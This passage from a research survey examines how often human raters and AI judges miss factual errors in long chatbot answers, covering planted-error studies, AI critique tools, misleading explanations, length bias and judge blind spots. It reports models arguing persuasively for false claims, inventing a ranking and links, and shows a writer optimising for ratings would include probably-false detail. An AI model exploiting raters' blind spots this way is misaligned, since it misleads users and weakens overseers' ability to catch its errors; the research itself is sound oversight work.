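The totals still give a range for the detection rate. An accuracy of 60.8% means 87 correct verdicts out of 143. If the experts accepted all 23 true claims, they caught 64 of the 120 false ones, or 53%. If they wrongly rejected all 23, they caught 87, or 73%. They therefore missed between 27% and 47% of the planted errors. The share they missed is probably nearer 47%, because the true claims were narrow and came with a supporting source, so the experts had little reason to reject many of them.

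A faulty answer key cannot explain this, because the experts agreed with 99.3% of the verdicts once the researchers revealed the hidden claims. The experts had also reported high confidence in their first round of labels.

The researchers also showed them which sentences to check, an advantage that ordinary raters lack. In the last section's model, this means that they checked every claim that counted (*c* = 1), so their detection rate of 53% to 73% estimates *d*, the chance of recognising a false claim. The example in that section set *d* at 0.6. A reader as good as these experts who checked only a fifth of the claims would miss both errors in Dallmeer's biography 73% to 80% of the time.

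That is probably too hopeful for most raters, who are not experts on the subject and have minutes rather than hours. But the researchers designed the planted errors to be hard to notice, and a typical chatbot error may be easier. Expertise was also narrow. In the pilot, a specialist in training language models with reinforcement learning was slower and less accurate on a report about models that retrieve documents, although both subjects are in the same field. A second checker from a slightly different specialty tended to defer to the first, so asking two experts may produce agreement without making the labels more accurate.

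Non-specialist paid raters scored higher on easier material. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave 475 people from the recruitment site Prolific sentences from real answers by Google's Gemini. The raters could search the web and checked about 25 sentences an hour. They judged 75.1% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, and taking the majority verdict of the five or six people who rated each sentence raised this to 80.6%. These figures are again accuracies, not detection rates. Comparing them with the experts' 60.8% would be unfair to the experts, because most of their hidden claims were false by design.

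### Written critiques

In the experiments so far, people knew which sentence or conclusion to judge. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI studied the harder task of finding flaws in a text without being told where to look. They used short summaries of one aspect of a longer passage, such as a story's setting. Some summaries had a hidden flaw because the researchers had asked the writers to mislead the reader. Other people wrote down every criticism they could think of, with access to the source passage of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words and as much time as they wanted.

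Without help, readers found the planted flaw 27% of the time. Other readers saw the same kind of summary with eight criticisms from a language model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore, and they found the flaw 45% of the time. Even with the criticisms and the source on the screen, they missed more than half of the planted flaws.

Help also made people write about 50% more criticisms, some of which could have been unfair. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unaided criticisms valid and 71% of the aided ones. Valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and the validity rates imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. People edited only 15.3% of the criticisms they took from the model.

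The critiques also lowered the overall ratings. Without help, people criticised 54% of the summaries that a model had written and rated them 5.6 out of 7 on average. With help, they criticised 78% and gave an average of 4.9. The original ratings were apparently higher partly because people had missed flaws, although the extra criticisms included many small complaints, chiefly about missing information. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that a model can recognise a poor summary without being able to explain what is wrong with it, so a lack of criticism from a model is weak evidence that a text is sound.

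Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), another OpenAI team, tested the same idea on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. To make the test harder for models, the contractors checked that an existing critic model missed each bug at least once in three attempts. Other contractors, from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers for training, then reviewed the code. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques, each caught substantially more of the bugs than the reviewers did.

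McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors writing fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and last to the difficulty of the bugs. They acknowledge that some people could surely beat the models, but the contractors were a fair sample of those whose ratings OpenAI was using at the time. They also ran CriticGPT on answers that such raters had called "flawless", most of which were not about code, and it identified hundreds of errors.

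CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and longer critiques contained more of them. Contractors who started from its critique often deleted some of its comments and only occasionally added their own. Together, a contractor and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, a second contractor preferred the team's critique to an unaided person's more than 60% of the time.

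This kind of help suits code better than biography because a programmer can often confirm a bug by running the code or reading the lines the critic quotes. If a critic claims that Dallmeer's textbook came out in 1966, a rater can't choose between that date and the one in the answer without a source.

### Explanations, highlights and evidence

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared ways of helping people judge whether a claim is true. Eighty crowdworkers each judged 20 claims, half of them false, that other people had written from Wikipedia to fool readers. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, and a third saw a short ChatGPT explanation of why the claim was true or false. A fourth saw two ChatGPT explanations, one for the claim and one against it, and the fifth saw the paragraphs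 with a single explanation. ChatGPT based its explanations on the same paragraphs, and its verdict was correct for 78% of the claims.

| What people saw | When ChatGPT's verdict was right | When it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | not given |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% | not given |
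| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Overall, people were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. Using the explanation took less than half as long as using the paragraphs, but when it was wrong, people did worse than those who had no help, and they spent no longer on these claims than on others. Those who caught a wrong explanation mostly noticed that it contradicted itself, as Friedman and colleagues' participants did with the reversed conclusions. Many others wrote that it looked convincing or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the subject.

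The choice between the two aids depends on how often the model is right. If *a* is the share of claims on which it is right, the explanation gives higher average accuracy when

> 0.87a + 0.35(1 − a) > 0.79a + 0.54(1 − a)

which holds when *a* is above about 70%. Newer models are right more often, so explanations might now win easily on average. If a model were right about 95% of the claims and people behaved as they did in this experiment, they would be right 84% of the time with its explanations and 78% with the paragraphs. But they would catch only 35% of its errors instead of 54%, and they would do worse than if they had simply copied its verdicts. For someone who wants to find a model's mistakes, the average is the wrong thing to look at.

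Neither of the two attempts to fix the problem worked well. Showing people arguments on both sides helped when the single explanation had been wrong, but they did worse when it had been right, because ChatGPT could argue persuasively for a false claim. In one example, it invented a ranking to support a statement about a baseball manager's record. Showing the paragraphs along with the explanation took as much time as showing the paragraphs alone and left people more likely to accept a wrong verdict, although that difference could have been due to chance. People spent two and a half minutes, too little to read all ten 188-word paragraphs, which would take nearly eight minutes at an ordinary speed.

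Highlighting has a similar drawback. In *HoT* (2025), researchers gave 63 students answers to arithmetic and reading questions, some with highlights that linked parts of the reasoning to facts in the question. Students with highlights worked nearly 25% faster and recognised 84.5% of the correct answers, compared with 78.8% for students without them. But they recognised only 54.8% of the incorrect answers, fewer than students without highlights, because the highlights made both correct and incorrect answers look better supported.

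Highlights could instead mark the parts that might be wrong. *GenAudit* (2024) presents a tool that compares a text with a source document, suggests corrections and highlights the evidence. Users can set how unsure the tool must be before it proposes a different wording. A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. The researchers expect many users to prefer false alarms to missed errors. They also report that only about 4% of the words in machine-written summaries are wrong, so even a good tool would mark a lot of correct text. If it marked 90% of the wrong words and 5% of the right ones in a 500-word summary, 18 of the 42 marked words would be wrong.

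More recent experiments have looked for aids that inform people without telling them what to think. Jain and colleagues built an AI checker that judges an answer claim by claim, quotes from its evidence and explains its reasoning. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict and used the share of runs that agreed with it to measure confidence. The checker judged 87.7% of the Gemini sentences correctly, a much higher share than the human raters did.

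On the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, though, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority of human raters were right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide those sentences and the checker decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers then tried ten forms of assistance on the 280 sentences. Showing people the checker's verdict, explanation or confidence made them rely on it too much. Showing them only the search results and quotations worked best, because it helped when the checker was right and did not hurt when it was wrong. This raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, which means that people with this help judged roughly 85% of the 280 sentences correctly.

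As the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help made them worse. Most experiments of this kind, including Si and colleagues', test people in a single session and would not detect such a change. The same problem could affect companies that train a stable group of raters and give them the same tool for months.

Explanations do not always mislead readers. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), researchers gave 208 crowdworkers a fact-checking system and varied the kind of explanation, how certain the system was and whether it was right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which summarises the results, reports that people relied on the system no more with explanations than without them, and often used the evidence to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations. Participants who thought they relied heavily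 on the system used its explanations more, while those who thought they relied on it less used the evidence more. The evidence may have protected them, but Si and colleagues' participants accepted wrong explanations more than half of the time even with ten encyclopedia paragraphs beside them. The results may differ because a short quotation that bears directly on the claim is much easier to use than ten paragraphs.

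*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that confidence scores and written explanations often fail to teach people when to trust a model, especially when the model is confidently wrong. Confident mistakes are the worst case for an evaluator because they are also the kind that an automatic check is least likely to refer to a person.

### Experts as auditors

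Huang and colleagues also used their experts in a process they call *Audit-then-Score*. After the experts had labelled the claims alone, an AI agent checked the same claims. Where it disagreed with a label, it had to submit its reasons and evidence. The expert compared these with the case for the existing label and changed the label only if the agent's case was stronger. The next agent then challenged the revised labels. The experts knew that the agents made mistakes and that their own earlier labels contained some, but they didn't know how good each agent was.

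| Round | What the experts did | Hidden claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Worked alone | 60.8% |
| 1 | Reviewed an agent built on GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | Reviewed a stronger agent, also on GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| 3 | Reviewed the stronger agent on GPT-5 | 90.9% |

Huang and colleagues also published how verdicts changed when the experts reviewed an agent. The final share of correct verdicts matches the first audit round, and the percentages correspond to these numbers of claims:

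| Expert alone | Agent | Expert after the audit | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |

The agent was right about 104 of the 143 claims (73%), somewhat better than the experts. Experts accepted its correction in 32 of the 40 cases where they had been wrong and it was right, and it misled them in only 4 of the 23 cases where they had been right and it was wrong. Si and colleagues' crowdworkers were far easier to mislead.

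Several things could explain the difference. The auditors were specialists, and their pay depended on the hidden claims. They also committed to a verdict before seeing the agent's, which reduced people's reliance on AI advice in research cited by Jain and colleagues. Their task was also narrower, since they compared two cases about one sentence, with sources they could open, and didn't have to find everything that might be relevant.

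The rise to 90.9% is harder to interpret. The experts reviewed the same claims up to three times, and no group did so without an agent, so some of the gain may come from the repeated review. The agents also improved each round, and a strong agent might have done nearly as well without the experts. On the full test set, the final agent agreed with the finished labels 87.2% of the time, but those labels already included corrections that the experts had accepted from it. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues replaced the experts with agents that reviewed each other's verdicts. The reviewing agents always did better on the hidden claims than the agents they reviewed did alone.

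Auditing took less of the experts' time than checking from scratch. On the test set, the number of claims that needed an expert's attention fell from 621 in the first round to 361, 247 and 182 in the audits, and the first round took about two thirds of the experts' time. The whole collection, including another 323 claims about computer science, took over 400 hours, or about 25 minutes per claim. Huang and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have reached 89.5% if the experts had reviewed a random three quarters of the disagreements in each round, and 76.2% if they had reviewed one quarter.

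For a rating company, reviewing disputes would be cheaper than asking people to check every claim, but it only helps where a dispute arises. In the first audit, the agent and the expert were both wrong about 16 hidden claims, and the expert corrected none of them. A false claim that both sides accept stays in the record until a better checker objects to it.

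## What an overall rating rewards

An overall rating does not show why the rater took points off, so researchers who want to know how much a factual error lowers the rating need both a score and a list of errors for the same answers. Different people should preferably do the scoring and the error-finding, because looking for errors may change how someone scores an answer.

### Scores and error labels from separate groups

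Hosking and colleagues collected overall ratings and fault annotations for 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of the texts, and people wrote the rest. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether each text had any of ten faults, including refusing a reasonable request, repetition, going off topic, factual errors and *inconsistency*, which means misrepresenting something in the request, as when a summary misreports the article. The second group had instructions to look facts up in Wikipedia or Google.

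The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the first group's scores from the second group's labels:

> score ≈ constant − w₁ × (refusal) − w₂ × (factual error) − … − w₁₀ × (repetition)

Each fault counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, so its weight *w* is the number of points a text with that fault is expected to lose. The weights come from a *Lasso* regression, which penalizes large weights and so pushes the weights of unimportant faults to zero.

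Six of the ten faults lowered the scores. Refusals lowered them the most, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller weights. The other four faults showed no effect, but they were also the rarest, so the data could hardly have revealed one. Rarity doesn't explain why refusals had a larger weight than factual errors, because the Lasso penalty shrinks the weights of rare faults the most, and refusals were rarer, at about 2% of texts against 6%.

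Noisy labels may partly explain why factual errors seem to affect overall ratings so little. The annotators who marked errors agreed well about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well about factual errors (0.64), and unreliable labels make a fault's effect on the rating look smaller than it is. The annotators also flagged factual errors more often in human-written texts (8.3%) than in any model's.

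The regression also cannot show whether the scorers missed factual errors or noticed and forgave them. The pay suggests that many missed them. Scorers received 30 pence per pair of texts and error-markers 60 pence, and median pay was more than £13 an hour. A typical scorer therefore spent less than a minute and a half on two texts, and a typical error-marker spent less than three minutes checking two texts for ten possible faults each.

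Some of the pairs contained a trap, in which one of the two texts was the same model's answer to a different request. Someone who had asked for a sloe gin recipe, for example, might see instructions for something else. People rated the misplaced text lower more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. The people marking errors correctly called these texts irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. The mismatch did not make the texts any less accurate, and the instructions said to judge factual errors regardless of the request. They did not mark more repetition or refusals. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an opinion of the whole text first and then let it influence each label.

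The people who marked errors also gave an overall score, and for nearly every type of fault their scores were more closely related to the errors than the other group's were. Hosking and colleagues see this as priming, since people who have just checked for a fault are more likely to count it. It could also be the effect seen with the trap, because a person who dislikes a text may both lower its score and find more wrong with it. If priming is the reason, having raters check facts before they give a score would make factual errors lower scores more, though at these rates it would also double the price of a rating.

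### Confident and cautious answers

A second experiment tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people find in it. Hosking and colleagues had five models write new answers under a hidden instruction to sound cautious and uncertain, to sound authoritative and persuasive, to use very simple language, or to use very technical language. A fifth set of answers had no special instruction. The five sets contained 1,500 answers in total. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully labelled about 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rate. The figures exclude refusals.

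| Manner of the answer | Factual errors, by crowdworkers | Factual errors, by the researchers | Crowdworkers' figure as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% of answers | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three manners by factual errors in the opposite order from the researchers. They thought the cautious answers had the most errors and the assertive ones the fewest. Their undercount of inconsistency was also largest in the assertive answers, where they reported 2.6% and the researchers 19.3%.

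The researchers' percentages come from only 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the assertive answers may not have been less accurate than the ordinary ones. The researchers also knew what they were testing. Their finding that crowdworkers undercount errors is much more reliable, because a fivefold gap in the ordinary answers is too large to be due to chance.

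But the gap exaggerates how much a single crowdworker misses. An answer counted as faulty only if most of the people who marked it agreed, with a tie counting as half. If four people each noticed an error 30% of the time, only about 22% of the errors would count under that rule. A rate of one in five may therefore mean that each person noticed nearly one in three errors, close to the 27% of planted flaws that Saunders and colleagues' unaided readers found.

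Caution also raised the models' refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

A third group rated how assertive and how complex the answers were. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, and complexity 0.53, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether sounding assertive made answers seem better or being good made them seem more assertive. They also found that answers from Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than answers from Cohere's Command models with the same quality score, but the models differ in too many ways to prove that RLHF was the reason. The larger Command model's answers sounded less assertive than other models' answers of the same quality, so an answer can earn a good rating without sounding certain.

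### Flawed long answers against correct short ones

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) deliberately included errors in some answers, so they knew which ones were wrong. They had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each of 40 questions that need no special knowledge, such as how to deal with stress. Six answers were about 100 words long and six about 50. At each length, one answer was correct, one had a minor factual error, one had about three minor errors and one had about three major errors. The other two were factually correct, but one had spelling mistakes and the other had the grammar of an intermediate learner of English. The researchers checked all the answers and edited those that didn't follow the instructions.

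The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. One answer about stress recommended ten hours of sleep and meditation guided by "John Zen". The major errors were absurd. Another answer advised drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practising "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Judges saw two answers to the same question and chose the better one or called a tie. The 377 crowdworkers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, had long records of accepted work and had to spend at least 20 seconds on each verdict. The 20 "experts" had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country and took about two minutes per pair, but they did not specialize in the subjects of the questions. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1 judged the same pairs.

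Wu and Aji converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every kind of answer starts at 1000, and if A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected result against B is

> E_A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5. After each comparison, A's rating changes by 32 times the difference between its actual and expected results.

| Answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
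|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| About three minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| About three major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

Among the crowdworkers, three major errors lowered a long answer's rating by 66 points, while halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121. Under the Elo formula, a 100-word answer with three major errors would have an expected score of 58% against a correct 50-word answer. Some crowdworkers may have clicked more or less at random, which would push all the ratings towards 1000, but that would shrink the effect of length as well as that of errors.

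The experts penalised major errors heavily. They would prefer the long answer with major errors to the short correct one only 31% of the time, compared with 49% for the long answer with three minor errors. Each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 expert comparisons on average, so rating differences of around 100 points could be due to chance.

GPT-4 was harsher than the human judges on major errors and much harsher on bad grammar, but it still rated the long answer with three minor errors 110 points above the short correct one. In its written reasons, it sometimes pointed out major errors in a long answer and still preferred it to a short correct one. The instructions to the model judges listed level of detail among the things to assess, so part of the preference for length came from the instructions.

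Wu and Aji then had judges rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This helped GPT-4, which gave the short correct answer 1158 on accuracy and the long one with three minor errors 993, the reverse of its overall verdict. The crowdworkers barely changed and still put the long answer with three minor errors (1036) above the short correct one (963) on accuracy. The experts rated those two about equal, and they thought the long correct answer more accurate than the short correct one, although neither had any errors. Like Hosking and colleagues' error-markers, both groups were apparently still judging the answer as a whole when asked about accuracy.

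### Why detail raises approval

A longer answer usually covers more of what the person wanted to know. Specific details may also make a writer seem well informed. Hosking and colleagues had expected technical language to make answers seem more accurate, but crowdworkers found about as many factual errors in the simple answers as in the technical ones. In Wu and Aji's experiment, a single invented name or wrong number lowered a long answer's rating by only 17 points with the crowdworkers and 25 with the experts. This result is equally consistent with readers taking specific details as a sign of knowledge and with their not looking at the details closely.

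Whatever the reason, a rater sees the benefit of an additional claim at once but often never sees the harm. Suppose that a true claim is worth 1 point to a reader and a false one costs her 9, and that a claim has a probability *q* of being false. Its expected value to her is

> (1 − q) × 1 − q × 9 = 1 − 10q

so the claim is worth including if it has less than a 10% chance of being false. A rater with the same values recognises a false claim only with probability *s* and credits the others as if they were true. The claim's expected effect on her rating is

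> 1 − 10qs

If *s* is 0.12, as in the earlier example of a reader who checks a fifth of the claims, the claim raises the expected rating whenever its chance of being false is below 83%. A writer who cared only about ratings would include the claim about Dallmeer's gold medal even if they thought it was probably false.

The numbers are illustrative, and real raters do not add up points. But the calculation shows why raters can reward unreliable detail even if they care a lot about accuracy. Raising the penalty for a false claim from 9 points to 20 would only lower the threshold from 83% to about 40%. How often a rater notices errors matters as much as how strictly she penalizes the ones she notices.

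The model also predicts that padding should not help, because a sentence that repeats an earlier one adds nothing the rater can see and takes time to read. The scores in Hosking and colleagues' first experiment fit this prediction, rising with text length up to a point and then falling where repetition became common.

### Taking length out of the comparison

If raters like length for its own sake, one remedy is to estimate how much it contributes and subtract it. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, describe a correction of this kind that Dubois and others proposed in 2024 for tests in which a language model does the judging. In simplified form, it assumes that

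> log-odds that A beats B = (quality of A − quality of B) + β × (length of A − length of B)

where β measures how strongly the judge favours length. Once a regression has estimated β, the *length-controlled win rate* is the share of comparisons A would win if both answers were equally long. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, its answers are one unit longer than its rival's, and β is 0.5. The log-odds of a 60% win rate are 0.41. Subtracting 0.5 leaves −0.09, which corresponds to a win rate of 48%, so the longer answers account for the whole of its lead.

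Borisov and colleagues report that the corrected win rates are harder to raise by writing longer answers, and that they match the Arena ranking, which is based on visitors' votes, better than the raw rates do. The closer match suggests that people on Arena care less about length than the model judges do, but not that they ignore it.

Hu and others, whose work Borisov and colleagues also summarise, argued in 2024 that longer answers win mostly because they contain more information. If so, correcting for length takes away credit that a fuller answer deserves. The correction cannot distinguish a biography that is longer because it covers the subject's career from one that is longer because it repeats itself. It also does nothing about accuracy, so if two biographies are equally long and the rater misses the errors in one, they will still get the same rating.

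Comparing answers of equal length avoids the need to correct for length. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) compared the most upvoted answers to 698 questions on the Reddit forum *Explain Like I'm Five* with answers by GPT-4, which they had instructed to write about the same number of words. People with degrees in the subject marked and explained the errors in both answers and said which they preferred.

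The experts chose GPT-4's answer 81% of the time on average across seven fields, ranging from 67% in physics to 91% in history. Length can't explain this preference. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's fluent, persuasive writing contributed, along with its smaller number of errors. Agreement between the experts was modest overall and no better than chance in physics.

The experts' data should show whether they prefer the answer in which they marked fewer errors, but the published comparison answers this only partly, because it compares preferences with average error scores for each field. Experts marked few factual errors in either kind of answer. They complained much more often that answers were incomplete or gave unhelpful examples and links, and some of GPT-4's links were made up. GPT-4 had the higher overall score in every field, but that score includes the preference itself,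 so it would favour the preferred answers even if errors had no influence. The field averages also don't show whether an expert who marked a false claim in an answer still chose that answer.

Sachdeva and colleagues also had a model revise answers to fill gaps that another model had found in them. Three people then compared the originals with the revisions for 50 questions from each of three collections. For the researchers' own collection, the three evaluators found every revision more complete and preferred 92% of them. For another, they found only 18% of the revisions more complete and the rest equally complete, and they preferred 60%. The third collection fits this pattern less well, because they preferred every revision but found only 62% more complete. Completeness therefore seems to matter a great deal, but other qualities seem to matter too.

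Results are similar in the largest recent collection of preferences, *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), which contains 1.3 million comparisons between long answers to about 300,000 questions. For a sample of 5,074 comparisons, the researchers scored both answers on nine qualities, using VeriScore for factuality, and fitted a regression that predicts which answer people chose from the differences in the scores.

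| Quality | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
| Grammar | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

If two answers were otherwise alike, the one rated a point higher for coherence on a five-point scale would have a 64% chance of winning. An answer with all its claims supported would have only a 55% chance against one with none supported.

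Faulty measurement must partly explain why that last figure is so low. VeriScore's "unsupported" label covers many claims that are merely hard to confirm, and Jahan and colleagues ran it with a small, cheap model. The preferences are also imperfect. About 70% of the sample comes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the researchers treated a comment as preferred if it had more votes than an earlier one. Voters read comments for fun and may not be trying to judge accuracy.

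The negative weight for relevance is also hard to interpret. Jahan and colleagues suggest that very detailed answers score high on relevance but lose in the comparison. However, language models scored relevance, coherence and completeness, and if those scores overlap heavily, the negative weight may be correcting for one of the others. The regression with all nine scores predicted people's choices 68% of the time, nearly as often as GPT-4o did when it judged the answers directly. When GPT-4o disagreed with people, it chose the longer answer more often than the shorter one (248 cases to 171).

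Despite these faults, the result agrees with Hosking and colleagues' regression, which used different people, texts and measures of accuracy. In both studies, people's choices depended much more on whether an answer did what they had asked, or was well organized, than on whether its facts were right.

### When a longer answer deserves its score

Preferring longer answers is often sensible. At the precision that Zhao and colleagues measured, and with the numbers of claims assumed earlier, a 500-word biography by GPT-4o has about 72 more supported claims than a 100-word one and about eight more unsupported ones. A reader would be right to prefer the longer one unless a false claim harms her more than about eight and a half times as much as a true one helps her. A false claim probably doesn't do that much harm to someone who is curious about an actor, but it may to someone writing his obituary.

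A rater can't make this trade properly if she doesn't see the errors. In the model above, where a false claim subtracts 9 points, the longer biography's additional claims are worth about −4 points to the reader. A rater who noticed only 12% of the false ones would value the additional claims at about +70 points. She would prefer the longer biography whether or not it was better, so her preference is weak evidence of which one to choose.

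The preference for length weakens or reverses in several situations. Hosking and colleagues' scorers marked down long texts that repeated themselves. The experts in Wu and Aji's experiment preferred a short correct answer to a long one with easily spotted errors. In both cases, evaluators could see the fault in the text. The positive weight for conciseness in Jahan and colleagues' regression also suggests that people prefer the more concise of two otherwise equal answers, although the measure reflects how densely a text is written, not how short it is.

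Short answers may also do better when the question is simple. Borisov and colleagues cite research in which users preferred short answers for simple tasks, and they built a test of such cases. Its 304 prompts include factual questions with a one-word answer, such as the capital of Australia, requests for a single line of code, and messages so vague that the best reply is a brief request for clarification. Each prompt comes with the shortest reply that is still correct and clear, and a model's score is the number of characters by which its answer exceeds that reply. If the shortest reply is "Canberra", a model that writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra." scores 29. Across 76 models, the typical excess varied about tenfold. The test measures only length, so it gives only indirect evidence about preferences, but it does identify a class of questions for which more detail adds little.

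### What published evaluations leave out

A study that reports only which model people preferred does not show whether they were judging accuracy or length. A reader would also need to know what the raters were told to do, how long they had and whether they looked anything up. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined how often researchers publish such details. They sampled the main language technology conferences of 2024 and 2025, read 284 papers in which people had evaluated long texts written by models, and checked each paper for 20 details that another team would need to interpret or repeat the evaluation.

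| Detail | Share of papers that give it |
|---|---|
| Which qualities the raters judged | 98% |
| Number of texts rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Guidelines for the raters | about 50% |
| Why the study chose those qualities | about 50% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Pay | 29% |
| Limits of the human evaluation | 19% |
| Statistical measures such as confidence intervals | 9% |

The typical paper gave seven of the 20 details and none gave all of them, though Mei and colleagues would expect only about 15 or 16 because not every detail applies to every study. They credited a paper for even a brief mention of a detail, so reporting is probably worse than these figures suggest. Their readers agreed on 81% of the yes-or-no questions in a trial set of five papers, so individual percentages could be off by a few points. Researchers may also have taken a step, such as training their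 raters carefully, without reporting it.

Half of the papers don't make clear whether rating "factuality" meant looking claims up or saying whether they sounded right. Seven in ten don't report what the raters were paid, so readers can't use the pay to estimate how long the raters worked, as they can for Hosking and colleagues. Only 22% describe any procedure to ensure the quality of the ratings, and 6% mention discarding bad data, such as ratings from people who failed an attention check. Among the papers that describe their raters, 13% used the researchers themselves.

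The evaluations are also small. Among papers that give the numbers, the median evaluation used 170 texts, and the most common number of raters was three. If one model won 55% of 170 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 47% to 63%, so the raters might have had no preference. None of the papers used a power analysis, the standard calculation of how many ratings a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

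Human evaluation of long texts is also becoming less common. Mei and colleagues, who used language models to classify conference papers on long texts, found that 61% included it in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. Half of the papers they read in full also used LLM judges. Some researchers now use people's ratings mainly to test whether an LLM judge can be trusted. This makes the quality of the ratings more important, but Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in how those papers reported them.

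## Automated judges that read the whole answer

An LLM judge reads a 500-word answer in seconds and does not get tired, so it should make fewer mistakes from haste or inattention than a human rater. But developers who want one verdict on a whole answer usually give the judge only the question and the answer, without any evidence, just as they do with human raters.

### Three ways to ask for a verdict

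Like a human rater, a judge can score one answer (*single-answer scoring*) or choose between two (*pairwise comparison*), often with a short explanation. In a third mode, *reference-guided grading*, it scores an answer alongside a reference text that the developer considers correct.

Suppose the biography of Dallmeer has only one error, the gold medal. A judge that sees only the biography can check the medal only against what it learned in training, because nothing else in the biography contradicts it. Even if the judge detects the error, the score might not reflect it. On a five-point scale proportional to factual precision, an answer with 19 of 20 claims right would get 4.75, which rounds to 5.

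A second biography helps the judge if it mentions the prize for the best paper instead of the medal, because the two texts then disagree, but the judge still has to know which is right. If the second biography leaves out the honour, there is no disagreement to notice, and if it repeats the medal, the error counts equally against both. The judge also has to weigh the medal against every other difference between the texts. In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 ranked long answers with three minor errors above short correct ones.

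A judge can use a reference to check only the points the reference covers. If it doesn't mention Dallmeer's honours, the judge can't use it to determine whether the answer's claim about the medal is true or made up.

### Altered answers that kept their scores

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) measured how often judges of that time missed faults in answers. For its test, called FBI, GPT-4-Turbo answered 500 prompts and then rewrote its answers to introduce particular faults, and students checked every rewritten answer. In 1,884 of the 2,400 altered answers, one of 22 kinds of change made the answer worse. The other 516 had harmless changes, such as paraphrases, and should have kept their scores.

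Of the damaged answers, 483 had a factual fault. Typical alterations swapped one name for another, changed a date from 1987 to 1887, or reversed a statement's meaning. In 69 of them, GPT-4-Turbo had removed an important fact, which is an omission rather than a false claim.

The researchers defined a miss differently for each mode. In single-answer scoring, the judge missed the damage if it gave the altered answer the same score as the original. In pairwise comparison, it missed if it did not choose the original. With a reference, it missed if it gave the altered answer full marks.

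| How GPT-4-Turbo judged | Missed factual damage | Left a harmless change unpunished |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, with an explanation | 54% | 71% |
| One answer, told which quality to judge and how to score it | 76% | 97% |
| Two answers, verdict only | 52% | 93% |
| Two answers, told which quality to judge and given rules | 42% | 72% |
| One answer beside a reference | 11% | 63% |

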